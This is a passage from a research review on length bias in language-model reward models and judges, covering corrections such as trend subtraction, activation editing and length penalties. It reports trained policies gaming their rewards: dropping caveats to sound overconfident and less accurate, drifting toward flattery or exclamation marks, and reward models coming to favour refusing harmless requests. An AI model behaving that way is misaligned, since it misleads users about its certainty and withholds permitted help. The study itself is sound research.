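| Model and prompt | Humans | Raw judge | Corrected judge | Humans, matched length | Judge, matched length |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
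| GPT-4 Turbo, concise | 10.8 | 16.0 | 35.2 | 29.6 | 28.4 |
| GPT-4 Turbo, detailed | 61.6 | 65.8 | 54.1 | 56.0 | 55.4 |
| GPT-4 Turbo, enhanced | 66.7 | 70.2 | 49.4 | 58.9 | 57.8 |
| Llama 3 70B, concise | 5.7 | 11.1 | 25.7 | 7.2 | 6.1 |
| Llama 3 70B, detailed | 46.1 | 50.8 | 38.6 | 42.0 | 43.0 |
| Llama 3 70B, enhanced | 53.5 | 56.5 | 42.6 | 51.6 | 50.9 |
| Qwen1.5 72B, concise | 9.2 | 13.2 | 31.0 | 8.6 | 7.4 |
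| Qwen1.5 72B, detailed | 45.5 | 42.7 | 38.5 | 40.0 | 38.9 |
| Qwen1.5 72B, enhanced | 46.6 | 48.9 | 40.6 | 43.2 | 44.0 |

For GPT-4 Turbo's concise answers, the judge's raw win rate was 5 percentage points above the human one, and the length-corrected rate was 24 points above. Across the nine rows, the average gap from the human votes was 3.9 points for the raw judge and 13.6 for the corrected one. Hu and colleagues conclude that adjusting for length after the fact is unreliable.

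That comparison is not quite fair, because the people in the first column voted on answers of unequal length, while the correction is supposed to estimate the result at equal length. The votes at matched length are a better standard, although they refer to a different length. By that standard, the corrected score for GPT-4 Turbo's concise answers is only 5.6 points too high.

The defence fails for the other two models. People gave Llama's concise answers a win rate of 5.7% against the ordinary baseline and 7.2% against a shorter one, so shortening the baseline hardly helped. Their corrected win rate was 25.7%. These answers may have left out too much. They may also still have been shorter than their references, which averaged 146 words within a range of 0 to 200.

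The enhanced prompt shows the opposite error. It raised GPT-4 Turbo's raw win rate from 50% to 70.2%, and the correction removed the whole gain. Yet when the answers were similar in length, people preferred the enhanced ones 58.9% of the time. Some of the improvement was apparently real, but the regression attributed it to length, much as it did with Model A's content.

At matched length, the judge's and the humans' results in this table always agree to within about a point. This is surprisingly close, because random disagreements on even a tenth of the 805 instructions would often produce a larger gap. The result needs repeating with other raters before anyone relies on it.

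### Agreeing on the order, not the score

Hu and colleagues' findings need not conflict with those of Dubois and colleagues, whose correction raised AlpacaEval's rank correlation with Chatbot Arena. Hu and colleagues looked at the size of the scores, while a rank correlation depends only on the order of the models.

Ranking the nine rows of the table by corrected score gives almost the same order as ranking them by human votes. Only the top two, GPT-4 Turbo's detailed and enhanced answers, change places. The rank correlation with human votes is 0.98 for both the corrected and the raw scores. This is limited evidence, since there are only nine rows and the concise answers are easy to place last. Still, the two studies are compatible, because the correction brings the scores closer together but mostly keeps their order. The corrected scores span 28 points, compared with 61 for the human votes.

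This matters less to someone choosing the best of several models, who needs only their order, than to a developer deciding whether a new prompt or training method is worth its cost. The developer needs to know the size of the difference, and the correction could be badly misleading about that.

### Whether votes are the right target

Both studies treat human choice as the standard, but people may themselves favour longer answers. Dubois and colleagues call Chatbot Arena a "silver standard" and note that its users may attend more to surface features than to whether an answer is true.

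Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024), in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, found a bias of this kind on questions with known answers. Participants read a language model's answer to a multiple-choice or trivia question, with an explanation, and estimated the probability that the answer was correct. The experimenters varied the explanation's length and how confident it sounded. Longer explanations made people more confident in the answer, even when the extra length did not make it more accurate.

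The participants were rating confidence, not choosing between answers, and most had little expertise in the subjects. But the result shows how a vote for the longer answer could be sincere and still mistaken. If leaderboard voters behave like this, a correction that matches their votes perfectly will make the judge agree with them but preserve their bias, so the judge's scores can still go against the reader's interests.

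Preferences for length also vary between groups and tasks. People in Bharadwaj and colleagues' study mostly preferred the shorter of two rewrites, while those in Hu and colleagues' study usually preferred GPT-4 Turbo's detailed answers to its ordinary ones. The longer rewrites probably added little information and the detailed answers probably added more, so both groups may have judged sensibly. If so, removing all influence of length from their votes would make the ranking worse.

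For questions with known answers, a benchmark could replace the vote with a test of whether readers reach the right conclusion. Steyvers and colleagues did something close to this when they checked how well people's confidence separated correct answers from incorrect ones. A padded explanation that makes a wrong answer more convincing would lower a model's score on such a test, however long the explanation is relative to the baseline.

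## What happens when length is removed from the reward

Removing length from the reward should have a different effect under each of the three explanations of length bias. If length is a noisy sign of quality, the corrected reward model has less information about quality and should pick slightly worse answers. If policies pad their answers to earn more reward, they should stop padding, and the answers should be no less useful to the reader. If most of the harm occurs at lengths that raters never saw, a correction fitted to ordinary answers may be wrong at the lengths the policy produces.

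### Subtracting a length trend

*Post-hoc Reward Calibration* (Huang, Qiu and colleagues, 2025) corrects a reward model's scores without changing the model. It treats each score as a true reward plus a bias that depends only on length. To estimate the bias, it fits a smooth trend of score against length, using answers of similar length to predict the score at each length. It then subtracts this trend from the scores. *Reward Bias Substitution* notes that this method assumes the true reward doesn't depend on length.

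That assumption is false in the toy model, where length is content plus padding (L = c + p) and quality is content alone (V = c). Suppose the reward model is already perfect, so R = c. Longer answers still score higher, by 0.5 per unit of length, and the correction removes that trend:

corrected R = c − 0.5(c + p) = 0.5c − 0.5p.

Of 16 answers, the one that scores highest on this corrected reward has 1.25 units more content than average, compared with 1.77 under the perfect reward. Choosing the longest answer would do as well as using the corrected reward. The loss is smaller when length is a poor guide to content. The corrected reward still gains 1.62 units if only 16 in every 100 extra tokens are content, which is the highest estimate from Singhal and colleagues' data.

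In published results, subtracting the length trend from the reward raised accuracy on the RewardBench test set by an average of 2.93 points across 33 models. DPO on the corrected scores produced length-controlled AlpacaEval win rates about 7 to 9.5 points higher than DPO on the original scores.

In *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention*, Shinoda, Nishida and Nishida (2026) tested the same correction on RM-Bench, where the better answer has the more elaborate style on easy questions and the plainer style on hard ones. For the reward model FsfairX, the correction raised accuracy on hard questions from 50% to 80% but lowered it on easy ones from 88% to 60%. Overall accuracy stayed at 71%, so the correction only changed which questions the reward model got wrong.

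Shinoda and colleagues also used the corrected scores to label answers for DPO. The table shows AlpacaEval results for Llama-3-8B-Instruct, including those for a fixed penalty per character and for the neuron intervention described below.

| Reward used to label the DPO data | Average length (characters) | Raw win rate | Length-controlled win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (before DPO) | 1,968 | 32.1 | 26.1 |
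| FsfairX, uncorrected | 2,368 | 49.7 | 37.8 |
| Fixed length penalty | 1,881 | 46.9 | 44.0 |
| Length trend subtracted | 1,929 | 47.1 | 43.1 |
| Neurons held fixed | 2,345 | 51.2 | 39.5 |

Both length corrections made answers slightly shorter than before DPO, yet kept most of the improvement in the raw win rate. Most of the length that ordinary DPO added therefore contributed little to the win rate, even with a judge that tends to favour long answers, which supports the causal view. The loss was larger for Gemma-2-9b, where subtracting the trend lowered the raw win rate from 58.6% to 51.3%. Some of that drop could come from losing real content and some from the judge's bias towards long answers.

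The corrections also overshot and created a bias towards shorter answers. FsfairX scored the longer answer higher in 63% of the labelled pairs before trend subtraction, but in only 42% afterwards.

### Fitting a curve

A fixed penalty per token assumes that reward rises linearly with length. *Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF* found that an uncorrected reward model's scores flattened beyond roughly 100 tokens. Past that point, a fixed penalty would keep lowering the reward for longer answers even though the reward model had stopped raising it. The paper's method fits a curve to the relation between length and reward, then trains the reward model so that its scores no longer correlate with the curve.

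*Reward Bias Substitution* reports that removing length from the reward raised length-controlled win rates in all seven settings tested, produced shorter answers, and changed accuracy on preference data by less than a point. The settings covered best-of-n, DPO, GRPO and SimPO, a variant of DPO without a reference model.

Of the methods here, this one comes closest to addressing the extremal failure, at least when the cause is a straight line fitted to a curved relation. It can't show where readers stop wanting more text, because it is fitted to the reward model's scores and not to readers' judgements. The flattening is evidence against the simplest extremal explanation, in which the reward model's score keeps rising with length.

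### Training for invariance

*Beyond Reward Hacking* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) builds the correction into the reward model's training. The goal is counterfactual invariance, which means that an answer's score would stay the same if only a nuisance feature, such as length, changed. Ordinary data doesn't include both versions of an answer, so the training instead penalises the reward model when its representations of, for example, short and long answers are distributed differently.

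*Reward Bias Substitution* notes that matching those distributions doesn't guarantee invariance. In the toy model, matching them is also the wrong target. A score equal to content ignores padding, but its distribution still differs between long and short answers because long ones have more content. Forcing the distributions to match would again give a reward proportional to c − p. The method targets the causal failure but can remove the information that length carries under the regressional view.

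After PPO on film and restaurant reviews, policies trained with one version of this reward were less biased and classified sentiment more accurately than those trained with an ordinary reward model. Another version lowered accuracy on the film reviews by up to 21 points. Some of the policies trained with the ordinary reward model in that comparison scored below 50%, so the training runs may have failed.

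Kim, Oh and Lee's method addresses padding more directly by training on pairs that separate content from verbosity. It raised a policy's length-controlled win rate from 19.0% to 37.2% and shortened the policy's answers.

*Beyond Excess and Deficiency* (Bu, Huo and colleagues, 2025) provides some of the best evidence that removing length from the reward can go too far. It tested two existing remedies: balancing the preference data, and giving the reward model a separate output for length that developers then discard. Both more than doubled the failure rate on prompts where annotators favoured the longer answer. The paper's method keeps the length output and learns how much weight to give it for each prompt. GPT-4o preferred the policy trained with this method in 37% of comparisons and a policy trained on an ordinary reward in 28%, although the new method's answers were shorter (228 tokens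 against 261). The regressional view predicts this result, since length should then carry more information for some prompts than for others.

### Editing the reward model's internal features

Fein and colleagues remove a direction that tracks verbosity from a reward model's activations, much as *Opening LLM Judges* did for judges. They average the activations for verbose correct solutions to mathematics problems, subtract the average for concise correct solutions, and rescale the result to a direction d of length 1. For an answer with activations h, the corrected activations are

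h − (d · h)d,

which removes whatever part of h lies along d.

Both sets of solutions are correct and answer the same questions, so d should capture verbosity more than quality. The method therefore suits the causal failure better than subtracting an overall trend does. It reduced both the older DeBERTa model's preference for verbose solutions and the newer models' penalty on them, without lowering accuracy on concise ones.

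Shinoda and colleagues find the neurons whose activity correlates most strongly with length or with one of four other features of style, such as bold text and exclamation marks, and hold each neuron at its median value. In Pearl's terms, this estimates a controlled direct effect, with the neurons as the mediator. But a neuron that correlates with length may also carry information about content, in which case holding it fixed removes that information too.

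The intervention affected the two reward models differently. In GRM, a 2-billion-parameter model, it changed 1.7% of neurons and lowered the share of pairs in which the longer answer won from 54.9% to 51.7%. In FsfairX, it changed under 0.1% of neurons and the share barely moved (63.2% to 63.4%). Length-controlled win rates rose with both models, so for FsfairX at least, the improvement can't have come from a weaker preference for length. The researchers had chosen how many neurons to change by searching for the best accuracy on 500 benchmark examples, and that may not be the number that removes the bias.

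### A length penalty that reduced accuracy

All these methods target length, and their evaluations mostly test whether the preference for length has gone. *Reward Bias Substitution* examines what else changes. Its title refers to cases where correcting one bias leads the policy to exploit another feature correlated with that bias.

The main experiment trains Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct with GRPO on prompts from UltraFeedback. The reward is the score from Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B minus a penalty:

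reward = score − λ × (number of tokens / 100).

The experiment used three values of λ, with four training runs of 600 steps for each. With λ = 8, every ten extra tokens lowered the reward by 0.8 points. The policies then answered 1,000 questions from TriviaQA, stating a probability that each answer was right, and 1,000 multiple-choice questions from MMLU, a test of general knowledge.

| | Before training | λ = 0 | λ = 4 | λ = 8 |
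|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average length (tokens) | 192 | 204 | 188 | 170 |
| Stated confidence | 0.81 | 0.80 | 0.82 | 0.84 |
| TriviaQA accuracy | 0.56 | 0.56 | 0.52 | 0.41 |
| MMLU accuracy | 0.60 | 0.61 | 0.61 | 0.62 |
| Separation of right from wrong answers (AUROC) | 0.71 | 0.72 | 0.71 | 0.65 |

The last row gives the probability that the policy states higher confidence for a randomly chosen correct answer than for a randomly chosen wrong one. With the strongest penalty, the policy was wrong more often and stated slightly higher confidence, and its confidence was a worse guide to which answers were correct. Training without a penalty caused none of these changes.

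The proposed explanation is that hedging adds words, so a length penalty discourages phrases such as "I'm not entirely sure". Reward models also already score confident answers higher. Fein and colleagues found that adding such a phrase to correct answers lowered reward models' accuracy by 22.6% on average. The policy can therefore shorten its answers and increase its reward by dropping caveats.

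This explains the rise in confidence better than the fall in accuracy, which was the larger change. The gap between average confidence and accuracy grew from 0.24 to 0.43, and only 0.04 of that increase came from higher confidence. The experiment included no direct test of whether the policy gained reward by sounding confident, and no count of refusals, which would also lower accuracy. Stable MMLU scores are evidence against a general loss of ability, but MMLU answers are single letters, so the scores may not reflect damage to the way a policy writes out an answer.

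The strength of the penalty also matters. Training without one had lengthened answers by only 12 tokens. With λ = 4, answers returned to about their original length, and the changes in accuracy and confidence were small enough to be due to chance. The clear harm appeared with λ = 8, which made answers 11% shorter than before training. These results are stronger evidence against shortening answers well below their original length than against cancelling the growth that training causes. The size of the fall in accuracy at λ = 8 is uncertain, with a 95% interval of 0.29 to 0.52 for the final accuracy. The experiment also covers only one policy, one reward model and one set of training prompts.

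Other work suggests that different features can take length's place. In Shinoda and colleagues' experiments with GRM, Gemma averaged 0.50 exclamation marks per answer after ordinary DPO, 0.62 after trend subtraction and 0.66 with a length penalty. The increase did not occur with FsfairX. *Reward Bias Substitution* also cites a retest of Singhal and colleagues' length penalty in which policies drifted towards overcautious refusals, almost the opposite of overconfidence.

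A length penalty could also favour flattery, because answers that agree with the user can be shorter than those that criticise. *Reward Bias Substitution* analysed 14,375 answers from eight models to Reddit posts by people whom other users had judged to be in the wrong. After accounting for the model and the post, answers that endorsed the poster's behaviour were about 125 characters shorter than those that didn't. But in the GRPO experiment, the penalty had no significant effect on how often policies abandoned a correct answer when the user objected.

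### Correlations across prompts and within them

A second experiment uses best-of-n sampling to test trend subtraction and Fein and colleagues' activation method. Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct generated 64 answers to each prompt, and each of five reward models selected the answer it scored highest, with and without the corrections.

When all AlpacaEval prompts were pooled, subtracting the trend cut the average size of the correlation between reward and length from 0.316 to 0.037, nearly eliminating the bias by that measure. But best-of-n only compares answers to the same prompt, and within prompts the result was quite different. The table gives average correlations within prompts, followed by length-controlled win rates against the answers that the uncorrected reward model picked.

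| Reward model | Correlation, uncorrected | Trend subtracted | Activations edited | Win rate, trend subtracted | Win rate, activations edited |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 0.168 | 0.048 | 0.005 | 50.4% | 54.4% |
| AllenAI Llama 8B | −0.061 | −0.099 | −0.011 | 48.7% | 46.2% |
| Skywork Llama 8B | 0.134 | −0.065 | 0.087 | 50.1% | 51.5% |
| Skywork Qwen 8B | 0.065 | −0.138 | 0.032 | 48.2% | 51.7% |
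| Skywork Qwen 0.6B | 0.088 | −0.228 | 0.041 | 51.2% | 51.8% |

After trend subtraction, the four newer reward models all favoured shorter answers to the same prompt, and in three of them the correlation between length and reward was stronger than before. On grade-school mathematics problems, the correction had the opposite effect, and all five models favoured longer solutions.

For example, suppose a request for an essay gets answers of about 600 tokens that score around 6, and a factual question gets answers of about 100 tokens that score around 1. Within each prompt, length doesn't affect the score. But the trend across both prompts pooled together is still about 1 point per 100 tokens, and subtracting it puts a 700-token essay 2 points below an equally good 500-token one. In mathematics the pooled trend may slope the other way, because harder problems have longer solutions and lower scores.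 Subtracting a downward trend rewards length, which would explain the reversal.

The effects on quality were small. Trend subtraction changed win rates by less than 2 points in either direction, and its largest reduction in mathematics accuracy was 3.6 points, for the AllenAI model. The comparison may also favour the activation method, which learned its direction from long and short answers to the same prompt. Fein and Lamparth are authors of both that method and this test. A trend fitted within each prompt would be a fairer comparison. *Reward Bias Substitution* defines one but doesn't include it in the experiment.

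### Why a fixed set of answers can't settle the matter

*Reward Bias Substitution* proves that the same correction can help with one starting model and do harm with another, even when the results on the audit distribution are identical. This holds even if the developer knows the true quality of every test answer.

The proof constructs four cases that share the same reward model, correction and test answers, and differ only in the starting model. Suppose the reward is the sum of length, confidence and quality, each measured in standard deviations, and β, the strength of the KL penalty, is 1. The correction removes length from the sum. If the features are normally distributed, this changes the average of any other feature by the negative of its correlation with length among the starting model's answers. The numbers below follow the paper's proof, except that the correlation between length and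 confidence has the opposite sign, to match the idea that longer answers hedge more.

| Correlation of length with confidence | Correlation of length with quality | Change in confidence | Change in quality | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.5 | 0 | +0.5 | Success |
| −0.5 | −0.5 | +0.5 | +0.5 | Success with a side effect |
| −0.5 | 0.1 | +0.5 | −0.1 | Substitution |
| 0 | 0.5 | 0 | −0.5 | Overcorrection |

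Answers get shorter by the same amount in every row. No benchmark based on the fixed answers can distinguish the rows, because nothing it measures has changed.

The table also shows why the same correction could support different views of length bias. Removing length from the reward lowers quality if a model's longer answers contain more information, as the regressional view holds, but raises it if they mostly ramble, as Llama-7B's may have done in Singhal and colleagues' WebGPT experiment.

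Benchmark accuracy also fails to detect changes in the scale of the scores. Halving every score leaves the rankings, and therefore accuracy, unchanged, but it has the same effect on training as doubling the KL penalty. Subtracting length usually changes the spread of the scores, and a policy may behave differently for that reason alone.

The proof shows that misleading cases exist, but it doesn't show that they are common. *Reward Bias Substitution* cites a study that trained policies on ten reward models of varying accuracy. Accuracy on RewardBench had a rank correlation of 0.75 with the outcome under best-of-n and 0.61 under PPO. Fixed tests such as RewardBench are therefore informative, but they can't prove that a correction worked.

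The definition of substitution is also broad, since it covers any change in another irrelevant feature, even a decrease, when quality doesn't improve. In the paper's version of the third row, the second feature falls, so the policy exploits it less than before. If a length penalty also led to fewer bullet points, that would count as a side effect even if readers preferred fewer.

### What developers would need to measure

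A second theorem states that developers can identify which of the four outcomes occurred by training one policy with the original reward and another with the corrected reward, then comparing the answers that each writes (the policy-induced distributions). They need to compare both true quality and the other irrelevant features. This result follows almost directly from the paper's definitions of the outcomes. It is hard to apply in practice because nobody can measure true quality exactly or list every feature that a policy might exploit. According to the paper, such a test can only rule out substitution among the features measured.

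It advises developers to run best-of-n or a short period of reinforcement learning from at least two starting models, then report the length, confidence, flattery and correctness of the resulting answers, along with the spread of the reward scores. If the fixed test answers come from the starting model, developers can instead reweight them by exp(r/β) to approximate the trained policy. This approximation becomes unreliable when training favours answers that the starting model rarely writes.

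Length-controlled AlpacaEval partly meets this standard. It judges answers that the policy actually wrote, so the impossibility proof doesn't apply to it, and it estimates the change in quality. But it doesn't report changes in other features. A policy whose answers became shorter and more overconfident could get the same score as one whose answers only became shorter. Its quality estimate can also be wrong, for the same reasons that length correction is unreliable in general. *Reward Bias Substitution* cites an experiment in which a model's length-controlled win rate varied between 23% and 29% when only the requested length changed.

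When a correction lowers quality, the paper recommends trying weaker versions, such as subtracting a quarter or half of the length term. If a weaker version beats the uncorrected reward, the full correction was too strong. If none does, length was carrying information that was useful to the reward model. This would be a useful test of the regressional view, but neither of the paper's experiments on language models includes the full set of partial corrections. The GRPO experiment comes closest, with two penalty strengths, neither of which improved accuracy.

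### Thirty published corrections

*Reward Bias Substitution* also reviews 30 published works on correcting biases in preference learning, many of them about length. Five show quality falling in at least one setting, two only in the paper's own best-of-n tests. Another twelve report that the trained policy improved but don't track enough other features to rule out substitution. The remaining thirteen don't isolate how the correction affects the quality of a policy's answers. None measures how confident the trained policy sounds.

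Many of the corrections may have worked as intended, and missing measurements don't show that they failed. Some classifications are also open to dispute. For example, with Park and colleagues' length term, the win rate on summaries fell from about 56% to 45% at one setting of the KL penalty. They called the difference statistically insignificant, but *Reward Bias Substitution* estimates that it was significant.

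In one of the undetermined cases, a correction made the reward model worse in one respect before any policy was trained on it. *Patterning in Practice* (Wang, Donoway and Murfet, 2026) reduces a reward model's reliance on style by giving some training pairs less weight. Accuracy on one group of easy safety questions fell by 44 points. Wang, Donoway and Murfet traced the drop to pairs in which a long, helpful answer had beaten a short refusal. With less weight on those pairs, the reward model began to favour refusing harmless requests.
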